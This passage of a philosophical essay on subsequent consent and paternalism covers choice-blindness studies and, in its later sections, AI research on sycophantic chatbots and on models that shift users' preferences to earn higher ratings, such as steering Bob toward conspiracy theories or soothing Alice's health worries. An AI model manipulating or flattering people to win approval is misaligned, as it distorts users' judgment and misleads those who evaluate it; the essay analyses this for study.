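| Check | A case it handles | A case it does not handle |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the person thought beforehand | The scientist's victim objected before he brainwashed her | A child had no earlier opinion |
| Require that the change went through her reasoning | The man on the bridge approves after seeing the planks | Medicine ends a patient's mania without giving her any argument |
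| Ask whether she still approves once she learns how her approval arose | Ruth stops approving when she learns that Daniel invented the fallen tree | A convert is grateful for the methods that converted her |
| Ask whether she would approve if her values had been left alone | The convert would have been appalled by her own conversion | A child had no values of her own for her parents to leave alone |

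A person may have told someone what she thought before the intervention, which makes her earlier opinion easier to check. But relying on that opinion leaves out what she has since learned, as well as what someone has since done to her mind. For example, when Ruth told Daniel at six never to touch her keys, he hadn't influenced her opinion, but she didn't know that the bridge was out.

The requirement that a change go through the person's reasoning is closest to what Chwang had in mind, but it is too strict. Jessica's psychiatric directive asked for treatment during mania. If medicine helped to end her episode, it improved her judgment of her detention without persuading her of anything. The requirement is also too lenient, because a lie can work through sound reasoning. Ruth's conclusion that Daniel had spared her an accident would be sensible if a tree really had blocked the track. A better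 requirement is that the person reasons well when she approves, and that nobody has given her false information or kept important facts from her.

An intervener can tell the person how her approval arose and see how she responds, rather than imagine the result. This disclosure exposes most lies, but not a conversion so complete that she also approves of having been converted. Odysseus, after hearing Egan's Subtle Sirens, might calmly explain that he knows the song changed him and is glad it did. Disclosure can also unsettle sound approval. A woman who learns that she loves opera only because her father played it at breakfast may feel foolish for a while, even though her love of opera is still her own.

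Asking whether she would accept the intervention if it had left her values unchanged identifies the case of complete conversion. Unlike asking what she thought beforehand, this lets her take the new facts into account. Ruth, with the values she had at six and the news about the bridge, would accept what Daniel did. But this check is a form of hypothetical consent, because it idealises by supposing that the person's values had not changed. Someone who uses it to defend subsequent consent can no longer claim to rely only on what the person actually accepted. It also gives an absurd result for Jessica if we imagine her judgment left as it was during the mania.

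For adults, the last two checks work best together. If a woman still approves after being told everything, and the people who knew her before think she would always have wanted this, there is little reason for suspicion. The checks conflict when she knows everything and approves of something that would once have horrified her. We then need to know whether someone manipulated her or she learned something.

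### Experiences that change what a person wants

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a child. Paul argues that a woman can't know what it will be like for her, however many parents she talks to, and that she may care about quite different things once she has a child.

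Suppose at forty this woman is glad she had her daughter. She is judging by standards that raising her daughter helped to shape. If her values had not changed, she might have preferred her old job and a quiet house. Few people would call her gladness manufactured, even though it fails the last check in the table. She has learned what motherhood is like by living it, and nobody arranged for her to reach a particular conclusion. She could have come to regret it, as some parents do.

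Sun gives a related example. Someone may know exactly how a dress looks and feels on her today and still be badly placed to promise to wear it, unaltered, to a gala in a year, because she does not know how she herself will change. By then she may have gained weight, become pregnant or stopped liking the style. A person's judgment before an intervention is therefore not a neutral standard for assessing her judgment after it. The earlier judgment was free of the intervention's influence partly because she had not yet been through it.

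Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this to nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler had defended nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein point out that this standard gives no single answer if the choice changes the person who is judging. A man might be glad to have become a priest if someone had steered him into the seminary, and equally glad to have married if someone had steered him away from it. Because he would approve of either nudge, we can't use his approval to decide between them, even if it is not manufactured.

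Approval can thus be reasonable without showing what the intervener should have done. Sun borrows this idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, who wrote about people who reason that they will be glad they did something. Harman considers parents deciding whether to treat their baby's deafness. If they don't treat it, they will come to love a deaf child and may not wish him any different. Their love will be reasonable, but it doesn't show that they were right not to treat him. Sun adds that a person can reasonably prefer an outcome that came about only because someone seriously wronged her.

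### An invented example with numbers

Researchers would have to vary outcome and persuasion independently to separate the approval that an outcome earns from the approval that persuasion causes. In an invented example, a clinic blocks the bank cards of 400 heavy gamblers for a month without their agreement. The block works for half of them, but a fault makes it fail for the other half, who lose as much money as before. Within each half, the clinic randomly assigns 100 people to a course that praises the clinic and its methods. It then asks everyone whether it was right to intervene.

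| | No course | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Block worked | 60 of 100 approve | 85 of 100 approve |
| Block failed | 20 of 100 approve | 75 of 100 approve |

Without the course, approval is 40 points higher among the people whom the block helped than among those it didn't. With the course, the gap is only 10 points, because the course adds 25 points where the block worked and 55 where it failed. The clinic would look much better if it reported only the 85% rather than the 60%, although the block did the same good with or without the course.

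The approval of someone who took the course is also weaker evidence that the clinic helped her. Since the block worked for half of the people in each column, the probability that it worked for someone who approves is

*P(worked | approves) = a / (a + b)*,

where *a* is the approval rate when the block worked and *b* is the rate when it failed. Without the course this is 60/80, or 75%. With the course it is 85/160, or about 53%, which is hardly better than the 50% we would guess without asking anybody.

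A different course might have the opposite effect. Suppose the clinic showed people their bank statements, and approval rose to 70 where the block had worked and fell to 10 where it had failed. If someone then approved, there would be an 87.5% chance that the block had worked for her. The bank statements change people's minds, as the praise does, but they make approval depend more on whether the block worked.

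Studies of involuntary patients can't make this separation, because they don't vary what staff say to patients about their detention. But a hospital could vary who talks to patients about it afterwards, for example by assigning some of them an independent adviser.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In a study published in 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed how easily people can come to endorse something that someone else arranged. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials he used a conjuror's trick to hand over the face they had rejected. Participants caught only about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning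 a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

In later work the same group got people to defend moral positions opposite to the ones they had just marked on a questionnaire. The group also found that people who had accepted a swapped photograph tended to prefer that face when choosing between the pair again. The false belief that they had chosen it had apparently changed what they liked.

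Asking someone for her reasons is therefore a poor way to find out whether her approval is her own. If staff tell a confused patient that she asked to be admitted, she may sincerely give a good explanation of why she wanted it. Still, most of these experiments involved quick, low-stakes choices, and the two faces were often fairly similar. They don't show that a patient who had refused an operation would fail to notice that it had been done anyway.

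An intervention can influence people's later view of it without deceiving them. In 2002 the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert described an experiment in which students on a photography course each had to give up one of their two best prints. Some could exchange the print they kept over the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. The students who could not change their minds later liked their prints more. People did not foresee this effect, and generally liked to keep their options open.

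If this carries over to interventions, people may approve most readily of those they cannot undo. That would be a problem for subsequent consent, because irreversible interventions should need the strongest justification. A surgeon who performs an unwanted permanent operation might get more approval than one who fits an unwanted brace that the patient can take off. But the students had chosen which print to keep, and someone who had no say may resent a permanent change more than a reversible one.

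### Chatbots that people like

The most direct recent evidence comes from people who ask chatbots for advice. They asked for the advice, so they are not victims of paternalism, but the chatbot they rate may have changed how they judge the matter they brought to it. A chatbot is *sycophantic* when it agrees with its users or flatters them too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases.

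The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. They assigned half to a sycophantic version, instructed to treat the user's actions as justified, and half to a version instructed to treat them as unjustified. People who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A separate experiment with 804 people, who read about invented users and the advice they received, gave results in the same direction.

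People were randomly assigned to a version, so the higher ratings must have come from differences between the chatbots, not between the people. Cheng and colleagues varied the chatbot, which corresponds to the course in the gamblers example. They also found that the sycophantic version was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view, which resembles Carter's withheld information. Users of both versions described their chatbot as objective or fair about equally often, so the flattered users did not seem to notice that anything was missing.

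The comparison is weakened by the other chatbot's instructions to treat users' conduct as morally unacceptable. People may have disliked its harshness as much as they liked the flattery. The live experiment also didn't establish who had been in the wrong, so some of the users who felt more justified may have been right. The ratings may also reflect the pleasure of hearing that one is right, without any change in the user's standards. Even so, a company would be mistaken to treat high ratings as proof of good advice.

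Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might like sycophancy less once they could see it, just as we stop trusting a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. The disclosure check from the table would test this, but they did not run it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the authors work. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less true to her own values, or her actions less in line with those values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't say what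 she thinks.

They do not count every change as harmful. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS has lost a skill, but she can still see the world accurately and act on her values.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows a user's real values. Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The researchers say this may reveal a weakness in training chatbots on people's immediate preferences, but might also reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide.

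Some users sent personal messages that the chatbot had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These people still had the values they needed to object. The researchers found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%, but no detectable case in which a user's value judgments had actually been distorted. The absence of such cases is hard to interpret because one of the main signs they looked for was regret, and a user whose values had changed completely would have nothing to regret. We would expect to find no cases if chatbots never change people's values, but also if they change them so thoroughly that nobody complains.

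The same difficulty arises in formal models of AI systems that change people's preferences, because the modeler has to decide which preferences the system should satisfy.

### Tampering with the other two tests

Prior consent can be manufactured too. A surgeon might frighten a patient into signing a form, or a controlling husband might dictate his wife's psychiatric directive. But the operation or detention can't have produced the consent, because it hasn't happened yet. Anyone who wants to manipulate the patient has to do so separately and in advance, which gives other people a chance to notice. An independent physician can speak to her alone, and she has time to think and change her mind. Once a hospital has detained her, its staff may have weeks to persuade her that the detention was right and a strong reason to do so, and if anyone discovers the manipulation, it is too late to prevent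 the detention.

This advantage shrinks when the same people intervene repeatedly. A patient's view of one detention influences her next directive, so an endorsement produced by the first detention can lead her to consent in advance to another. Jessica's revised directive is less suspect because she approved of only some parts of her treatment, and a patient whom the hospital had simply won over would be more likely to approve of everything.

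Nobody can pressure a person into hypothetical consent, because she never actually gives it. The usual danger is that the intervener chooses idealising conditions that suit him. But hypothetical consent also depends on the person's actual values, which someone may have tampered with years earlier. A cult leader can truthfully say that an unconscious member would want to go back to the compound, and he can say it more confidently the more thoroughly he has indoctrinated her.

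Computer predictions of what patients want have the same weakness. The personalised program that Earp and colleagues proposed would learn about a patient partly from her emails. Some people in Sharma and colleagues' study appeared to send messages exactly as a chatbot had written them, over dozens of exchanges. A program that learned from messages like these might give the patient's doctors a prediction of what the chatbot would have said.

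Interveners may also be tempted to use these suspicions to dismiss complaints. If Ruth is furious at breakfast, Daniel can say that her sister rang and turned her against him. Sometimes this will be true, but Sun argues that the standard should be high for giving consent and low for withdrawing it, because wrongly acting on someone's body is usually worse than wrongly leaving her alone. For a similar reason, Daniel should need better evidence to rely on Ruth's approval than to take her anger seriously. If he wrongly relies on her approval, he may take her keys again, which is worse than making an unnecessary apology.

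## What each test would have an AI do

Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Afterwards, she tells it to ignore all that and order her fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which of a person's preferences an AI should satisfy when they change. Alice's two instructions are much like the ones Ruth gives at six o'clock and at midnight.

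But the assistant can change Alice's attitudes until she approves of what it did, which Daniel could hardly manage in one evening. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that people end up more satisfied if it soothes their worries about their health than if it keeps encouraging them to eat well. So it soothes Alice's worries, and she goes back to eating badly and is truly content. She endorses what the assistant did, although it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

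### A model in which the person changes

AI researchers often represent what a person wants by a *reward function*, a rule that gives a score to each thing an AI might do. They train the AI to earn the highest total score, and they usually assume that the rule never changes. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has five parts:

1. the states the world can be in;
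2. the cognitive states the person can be in, where a cognitive state includes anything that affects how she scores the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions;
3. the actions the AI can take;
4. the probability of each new state of the world and each new cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action;
5. a reward function for each cognitive state.

The AI's actions can therefore change the person, and a person in one cognitive state can judge what the AI does to her in another. When Ruth is sober, she has opinions about how Daniel should treat her when she is drunk, which change once she is drunk.

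A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the AI does in every situation. The model is *normatively ambiguous* when no policy has the highest expected total reward under every reward function the person could come to have. Calculation alone then can't determine what the AI should do, because somebody first has to decide which reward functions count.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which keeps him as his ordinary self or returns him to it. Bob scores these actions differently depending on whether he is a conspiracy theorist at the time.

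| | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Over three steps, ordinary Bob would score an AI that always did nothing at +30 and one that kept showing him conspiracy theories at −300. As a conspiracy theorist, he would score the first at −300 and the second at +300. The example is normatively ambiguous because each version of Bob prefers a different policy.

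To get a single total, we have to say who scores each step. Let *Rₜ(a)* be the score that Bob, as he is at step *t*, gives to action *a*. Three ways of adding up a plan of *n* steps are:

- initial reward: *R₀(a₀) + R₀(a₁) + … + R₀(aₙ₋₁)*;
- real-time reward: *R₀(a₀) + R₁(a₁) + … + Rₙ₋₁(aₙ₋₁)*;
- final reward: *Rₙ(a₀) + Rₙ(a₁) + … + Rₙ(aₙ₋₁)*.

Under real-time reward, the person living through each action scores it, which may seem the fairest method. If the AI starts showing ordinary Bob conspiracy theories, he scores the first step at −100. He is then a conspiracy theorist and scores every later step at +100, so the total over *n* steps is *100n − 200*. The total for doing nothing is *10n*. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, by 20 to 0, but turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores higher over three steps, by 100 to 30, and over ten, by 800 to 100. An AI that maximises this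 total will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

Someone might reply that if this were so bad for Bob, he would score the first step far below −100, and even lower the longer the AI's plan. Carroll and colleagues answer that Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and neither version of Bob would ever have a reason to stop.

Maximising real-time reward can even go against a preference that all versions of a person share. In another of the paper's examples, a person's ordinary self gives the AI 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing him, while his influenced self gives 25 and 20. Both would rather the AI did nothing. But the influenced self scores both actions higher, so over three steps an AI can earn 45 by influencing him twice and then stopping, compared with 15 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues also prove that in simple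 cases, with two reward functions and a change the AI can't undo, an AI that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will change a person if her changed self would give higher scores on average in the long run.

Making the AI plan less far ahead would protect ordinary Bob, but it would encourage other kinds of influence. Readers may prefer clickbait to ordinary news at first, then become disillusioned with what the AI recommends. An AI that plans only one step ahead shows them the clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead can take their later disillusionment into account. YouTube experimented with longer-term planning partly to avoid clickbait.

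### Matching the objectives to the tests

Initial reward resembles prior consent, since it follows what the person wanted before the AI did anything. It protects ordinary Bob, who scores every conspiracy theory at −100, so the AI shows him none. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, it keeps showing him theories, and if he later stops believing them and wants the AI to stop, it makes him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Asking Bob again every month may not help, because he will ask the AI to continue for as long as it keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

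An AI can also satisfy someone's initial preferences by making him miserable. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. If the AI frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three, he drinks two, which is what he originally wanted. But he is now anxious and disappointed with himself, and scores the result at −5, whereas he scored his old habits at −1.

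Final reward resembles later endorsement, and it gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate. Even with a single step, doing nothing earns +10, while showing Bob a conspiracy theory earns +100 because he scores it after it has changed him. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge finished answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. An answer can flatter a reader or hide something from her before she judges it, which may be one reason chatbots learn to flatter.

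Hypothetical consent is closest to what Carroll and colleagues call *privileged reward*, where the designer picks one version of the person and uses only her scores. For Bob, nearly everyone would pick the ordinary version. But the paper has a second example with the same four numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want any nudges. Once she has exercised, she is energetic and wants the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she will be too tired to want it. Many people would pick the energetic Diana, though Carroll and colleagues admit that this may be paternalistic. Her scores match those of Bob the conspiracy theorist, so the designer can't use the scores to decide which version to pick.

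Designers could look instead for a person's *informed preferences*, those she would have if she knew the facts and made no mistakes. But an AI mostly has to infer these from what people say and do, and the same behaviour can come from different combinations of preferences and mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that even choosing the simplest explanation can't rule out that people are trying to get what they least want. Gerald Dworkin and the other driver in his example both left their seat belts undone, one out of carelessness and the other because he thought the belt more trouble than it was worth. An AI that only watched them drive could not tell which would be grateful for a reminder.

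These objectives match the three tests only loosely, because satisfying someone's preferences is not the same as having her consent. Under initial reward, an AI would refuse to order Alice fast food because she used to prefer eating well, even if she had never asked it to refuse. Bob the conspiracy theorist likewise never told anyone to turn him back if he changed his mind. Under real-time reward, a refusal is just a low score that enough later approval can outweigh. But if an act needs someone's consent, her refusal rules it out without any weighing.

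### The eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The table shows what an AI following each one would do to Bob and to Derek, whom they adapt from an example of Parfit's. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. The AI could motivate him to start, but he would hate being one.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the AI does to Bob | What the AI does to Derek |
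|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him, if it plans more than two steps ahead | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he already is one | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have developed without the AI | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
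| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with the AI planning one step at a time | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he already is one | Encourages him |
| Privileged reward | The version the designer picks | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
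| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Natural shifts reward avoids locking people in, because it allows for how they would have changed anyway. But without the AI, Derek would have gone on dreaming of poetry, so the AI would still score better by pushing him into it. Constrained real-time reward prevents this by forbidding the AI to affect his preferences at all. That also rules out good influence, including most of what people want from a teacher or a therapist, and in most of the paper's examples it leaves the AI with nothing to do.

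Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a way to allow some influence without first deciding which kinds are legitimate. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (the "UD" in the name) if every version of the person would give it at least as high an expected total as doing nothing. The AI may choose any such policy, unless another is at least as good for every version and better for at least one. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each possible future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided would be worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

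Pettigrew, who proposed averaging the values of past, present and future selves, later suggested a similar rule for nudges, which would allow a nudge only if the person judges it beneficial both before and after. This would rule out what the assistant did to Alice, since she would have objected beforehand. ParetoUD is stricter because it also takes into account versions of the person who will never exist. Suppose an AI could teach ordinary Bob to check where a news story came from. He would welcome the lessons, but the conspiracy theorist he could have become might hate them. ParetoUD would then rule out the lessons, even though nobody has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

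Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. Their examples are tiny, and they chose the scores themselves. But the AI in these examples knows exactly how every version of the person would score everything, which no real system does. If there is no neat answer even with that knowledge, better predictions of what people want will not provide one.

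### Endorsement with safeguards

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think ParetoUD would often require an AI to do nothing. They regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they try to govern rather than prevent it. Their AI would estimate what makes a person's life go well and try to improve it within certain limits.

One limit is *reflective endorsement*. At the end of some period, the person looks back on what happened and judges whether she would have preferred some readily available alternative. If *τ* is the course of events and *θ* is her state of mind at the end, the AI must keep her dissatisfaction *D(τ; θ)* below a set tolerance:

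*D(τ; θ) ≤ ε*.

This design rule applies the test of later endorsement and has the same weakness, because it takes her final state of mind as given. Bob the conspiracy theorist is delighted with how he turned out, so turning him into one satisfies the rule.

Kanwal and Tran add four other limits, which they call inner coherence, bounded influence, epistemic integrity and empowerment. Under inner coherence, the AI must not set a person's short-term wants too much against her goals and deeper values. Under epistemic integrity, it must not increase the factual errors behind her preferences. This second limit protects Bob if the theories are false, but it may not protect Alice. She could know exactly what fast food does to her and have stopped caring, and Kanwal and Tran do not apply the limit to disagreements about values.

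Bounded influence probably protects Alice best. The AI must compare her preferences with those she would have had under some baseline policy. It may not move them too far from the baseline in a single step, and the sum of the distances at every step must stay within a budget. But a lasting change keeps using up the budget after the AI has stopped influencing her. If the budget is 50 and the AI makes a permanent change of one unit, the total exceeds 50 at the fifty-first step after the change, whether the change was for better or worse. The formula also compares average preferences. An AI that was equally likely to make someone a fanatical supporter of either of two rival parties might leave the average unchanged, so its measured influence would be zero.

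Designers must also choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that when an AI teaches, the baseline might be a human tutor rather than no teaching at all. They admit that using no intervention as the baseline works badly for someone already addicted, because the addiction would keep shaping her preferences. They also leave the tolerances and methods of measurement open, so for now designers would have to decide these parts of the limits themselves.

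The last limit, empowerment, applies when the AI is unsure what someone wants. The AI should then keep her options open instead of committing her to its best guess. Of the five limits, this one best protects her ability to say no later, but it is the only one for which Kanwal and Tran give no formula.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have an AI meet the standards of a good assistant rather than aim to satisfy preferences, which they argue change too much across times and settings to guide a general-purpose assistant. They want everyone with a stake in these standards to negotiate and agree on them. When Alice asks for fast food, a good human assistant might remind her of what she said before, ask whether she has changed her mind, and order the food if she has. He could do this without a theory of whether her earlier or present preferences have authority. But a public agreement about how assistants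 should behave is not Alice's own consent, and people who disagree about paternalism will also disagree about what makes a good assistant.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that reliance on Claude is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it unless she has said that she wants to improve her own skills. This test is a form of hypothetical consent, with reflection as its idealising condition, but what she has actually said takes precedence. Claude often has only one conversation from which to predict what she would endorse.

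The constitution also warns that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. An AI can check for this warning sign before it acts, without having to guess how the person will later feel about the influence. The check would flag an assistant that was secretly soothing Alice's worries to raise her satisfaction, but not one that sincerely believed she worried too much and told her so.

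OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, concentrates more on methods. It forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by manipulating them psychologically, concealing relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively. Since October 2025, it has also included a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Rules like these are easier to check than a prediction about what someone would think on reflection, because an outsider can read a conversation and see whether the assistant left something out. Both documents describe the behaviour the companies want, but the training meant to produce it still depends largely on people's judgments of finished answers.

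### An AI that could do almost anything

In a 2023 exchange on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI far more capable than people that still cared about them a little might do so in the way some people care about animals. Those people want animals to get what they actually want, and they avoid doing anything to them that the animals would find perverse if they understood it. The condition "if they understood it" makes this a form of hypothetical consent.

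Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, was much less hopeful. He thought an AI could care about something close to people's preferences without doing what they would want, because there are many ways to decide whose preferences count and what it means to satisfy them. One way to satisfy people is to change them until they are easy to satisfy. The assistant did this to Alice, but an AI with direct control over people's brains could do it much faster.

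Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. He illustrated the general idea with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, and it seems clear that Fred would rather have that box, just as Mill's man would rather stay off the bridge.

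But the people Yudkowsky imagines have changed far more than Fred, who needs to learn only one fact. After a thousand years of thought, a person might want something she would now find baffling or horrible. Yudkowsky called this problem *distance*, and he wanted it to be easier for people's extrapolated wishes to stop the AI than to make it act. His proposal also concerns what humanity would want together, so Carroll and colleagues have to adapt it to treat it as a privileged reward for one person. Even if everyone's extrapolated wishes agreed, no actual person would have consented.

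Christiano had suggested a more modest kind of hypothetical consent in 2014. An *approval-directed* AI would choose whichever action it expected its human overseer to rate most highly if he considered the question at length. The overseer keeps his own values and gets only more time to think. The AI gains nothing by changing his mind after it has acted, because the rating is of the action, not of how he feels about the results. But it still has to predict the rating, and it could have influenced his values long before it acted.

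Suppose a very capable AI could painlessly remove envy from everyone's brain. Nobody has agreed to this in advance, but they might well agree if they were wiser, and nearly everyone might be glad once their envy was gone. The table compares how the three tests would work for this AI.

| | Prior consent | Hypothetical consent | Subsequent consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can other people check it before the AI acts? | Yes, if there is a record | Only roughly, and only under modest conditions | No, because nobody has given it yet |
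| Can the AI influence the answer? | Yes, by persuading people beforehand | Yes, by choosing the conditions or having shaped people's values | Yes, by changing people as it acts |
| Does it cover acts that nobody foresaw? | Only if people consented in general terms | Yes | Yes |
| Can a person still say no? | Yes, unless she has bound herself | Only if the AI also respects present refusals | She can complain, but she can't prevent the act |

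An AI's claims about what a person would agree to become harder to check as the AI becomes more capable. If a surgeon says that an unconscious patient would agree to an operation, the patient's husband can dispute it. If an AI says that the patient would agree to lose her envy if she thought about it for a thousand years, perhaps only the AI can work out whether this is true. Modest idealising conditions therefore have an extra advantage when an AI intervenes, because people who know the patient can judge what she would say if she were merely awake and informed.

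Prior consent is easier to check, but it would cover only a small part of what such an AI could do. Nobody has left instructions about having their envy removed, for example. People could sign a general permission for the AI to improve their minds, but it could then use that permission in ways they had never imagined.

A self-binding instruction could also be dangerous if an AI follows it too faithfully. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI, unlike a human, can credibly commit to carrying out a plan, provided the person cannot switch it off. This is useful for someone like Jessica, whose clinicians mostly never recorded using her directive. But Odysseus relies on sailors who would untie him if the ship sprang a leak, whereas an AI that took his order literally would let him drown.

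Subsequent consent is the easiest of the three for a powerful AI to obtain. An AI that can remove a person's envy can presumably also remove any wish to have it back. A well-meaning AI might do this by accident if it learned what people want mainly from what they say after an intervention.

Someone's present refusal is much easier to recognise than her hypothetical or later consent, although an AI could try to talk her out of it. People can usually answer, and a very capable AI could explain its proposal to millions of them at once and ask what they want, so it has no excuse for relying on what they would say about losing their envy. If a woman understands the offer and declines, the decision about her own mind is hers, even if the AI knows that she would be happier. An AI that cares about people would therefore need the three tests mainly when it can't ask, as with an unconscious patient,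 or when an answer can't settle the matter, as with a small child.

### Requiring all three kinds of consent

Since each test fails in its own way, an intervention could be required to pass all three before an AI acts without the person's present agreement. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 interventions, 800 of which are on the person's own terms. Each test approves 90% of those 800 and mistakenly approves 20% of the other 200. Within each group, the tests make mistakes independently of one another.

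| | Good interventions approved | Bad interventions approved |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 720 of 800 | 40 of 200 |
| All three tests | about 583 of 800 | about 2 of 200 |

Requiring all three tests prevents about 38 bad interventions, but the AI also withholds help in about 137 more cases where it would have been welcome. If all good interventions matter equally, and so do all bad ones, the stricter rule is worth having only if a bad intervention is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a missed good one. That ratio seems easy to accept for removing envy, since people can live with a little envy while the AI waits for an answer, but harder to accept for blood transfusions.

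The benefit also depends on whether the tests' mistakes are independent. If the AI has spent years shaping a woman's values, she may have agreed beforehand, would agree now and will approve later, all for the same bad reason. The same 40 bad interventions could then pass all three tests, and the AI would have withheld help 137 times without preventing any harm. A joint rule needs protection against this, such as limits on how the AI may influence people in ordinary conversation, or a person outside its influence who can check the answers.

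Taken literally, a joint rule would also forbid doctors to treat Enoch's unconscious patient, because she never agreed to anything beforehand. A better version would treat her silence as neutral and count only an earlier objection against treating her. The AI could then act if she would agree were she awake and informed, she had not objected beforehand, and it could expect her to accept the treatment afterwards by the values she already had. It would have to stop as soon as she was able to refuse. This version would allow the transfusion but forbid one for a Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing blood.

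The AI would do less for Bob if he were already a conspiracy theorist when they met. Ordinary Bob would have wanted someone to get him out of those beliefs, and he might be grateful later. But if he is sober and able to decide, and wants the AI to leave him alone, then under the rule the AI has no right to change him against his will. It could still offer him better evidence and argue with him, as Mill would allow, until he told it to stop.
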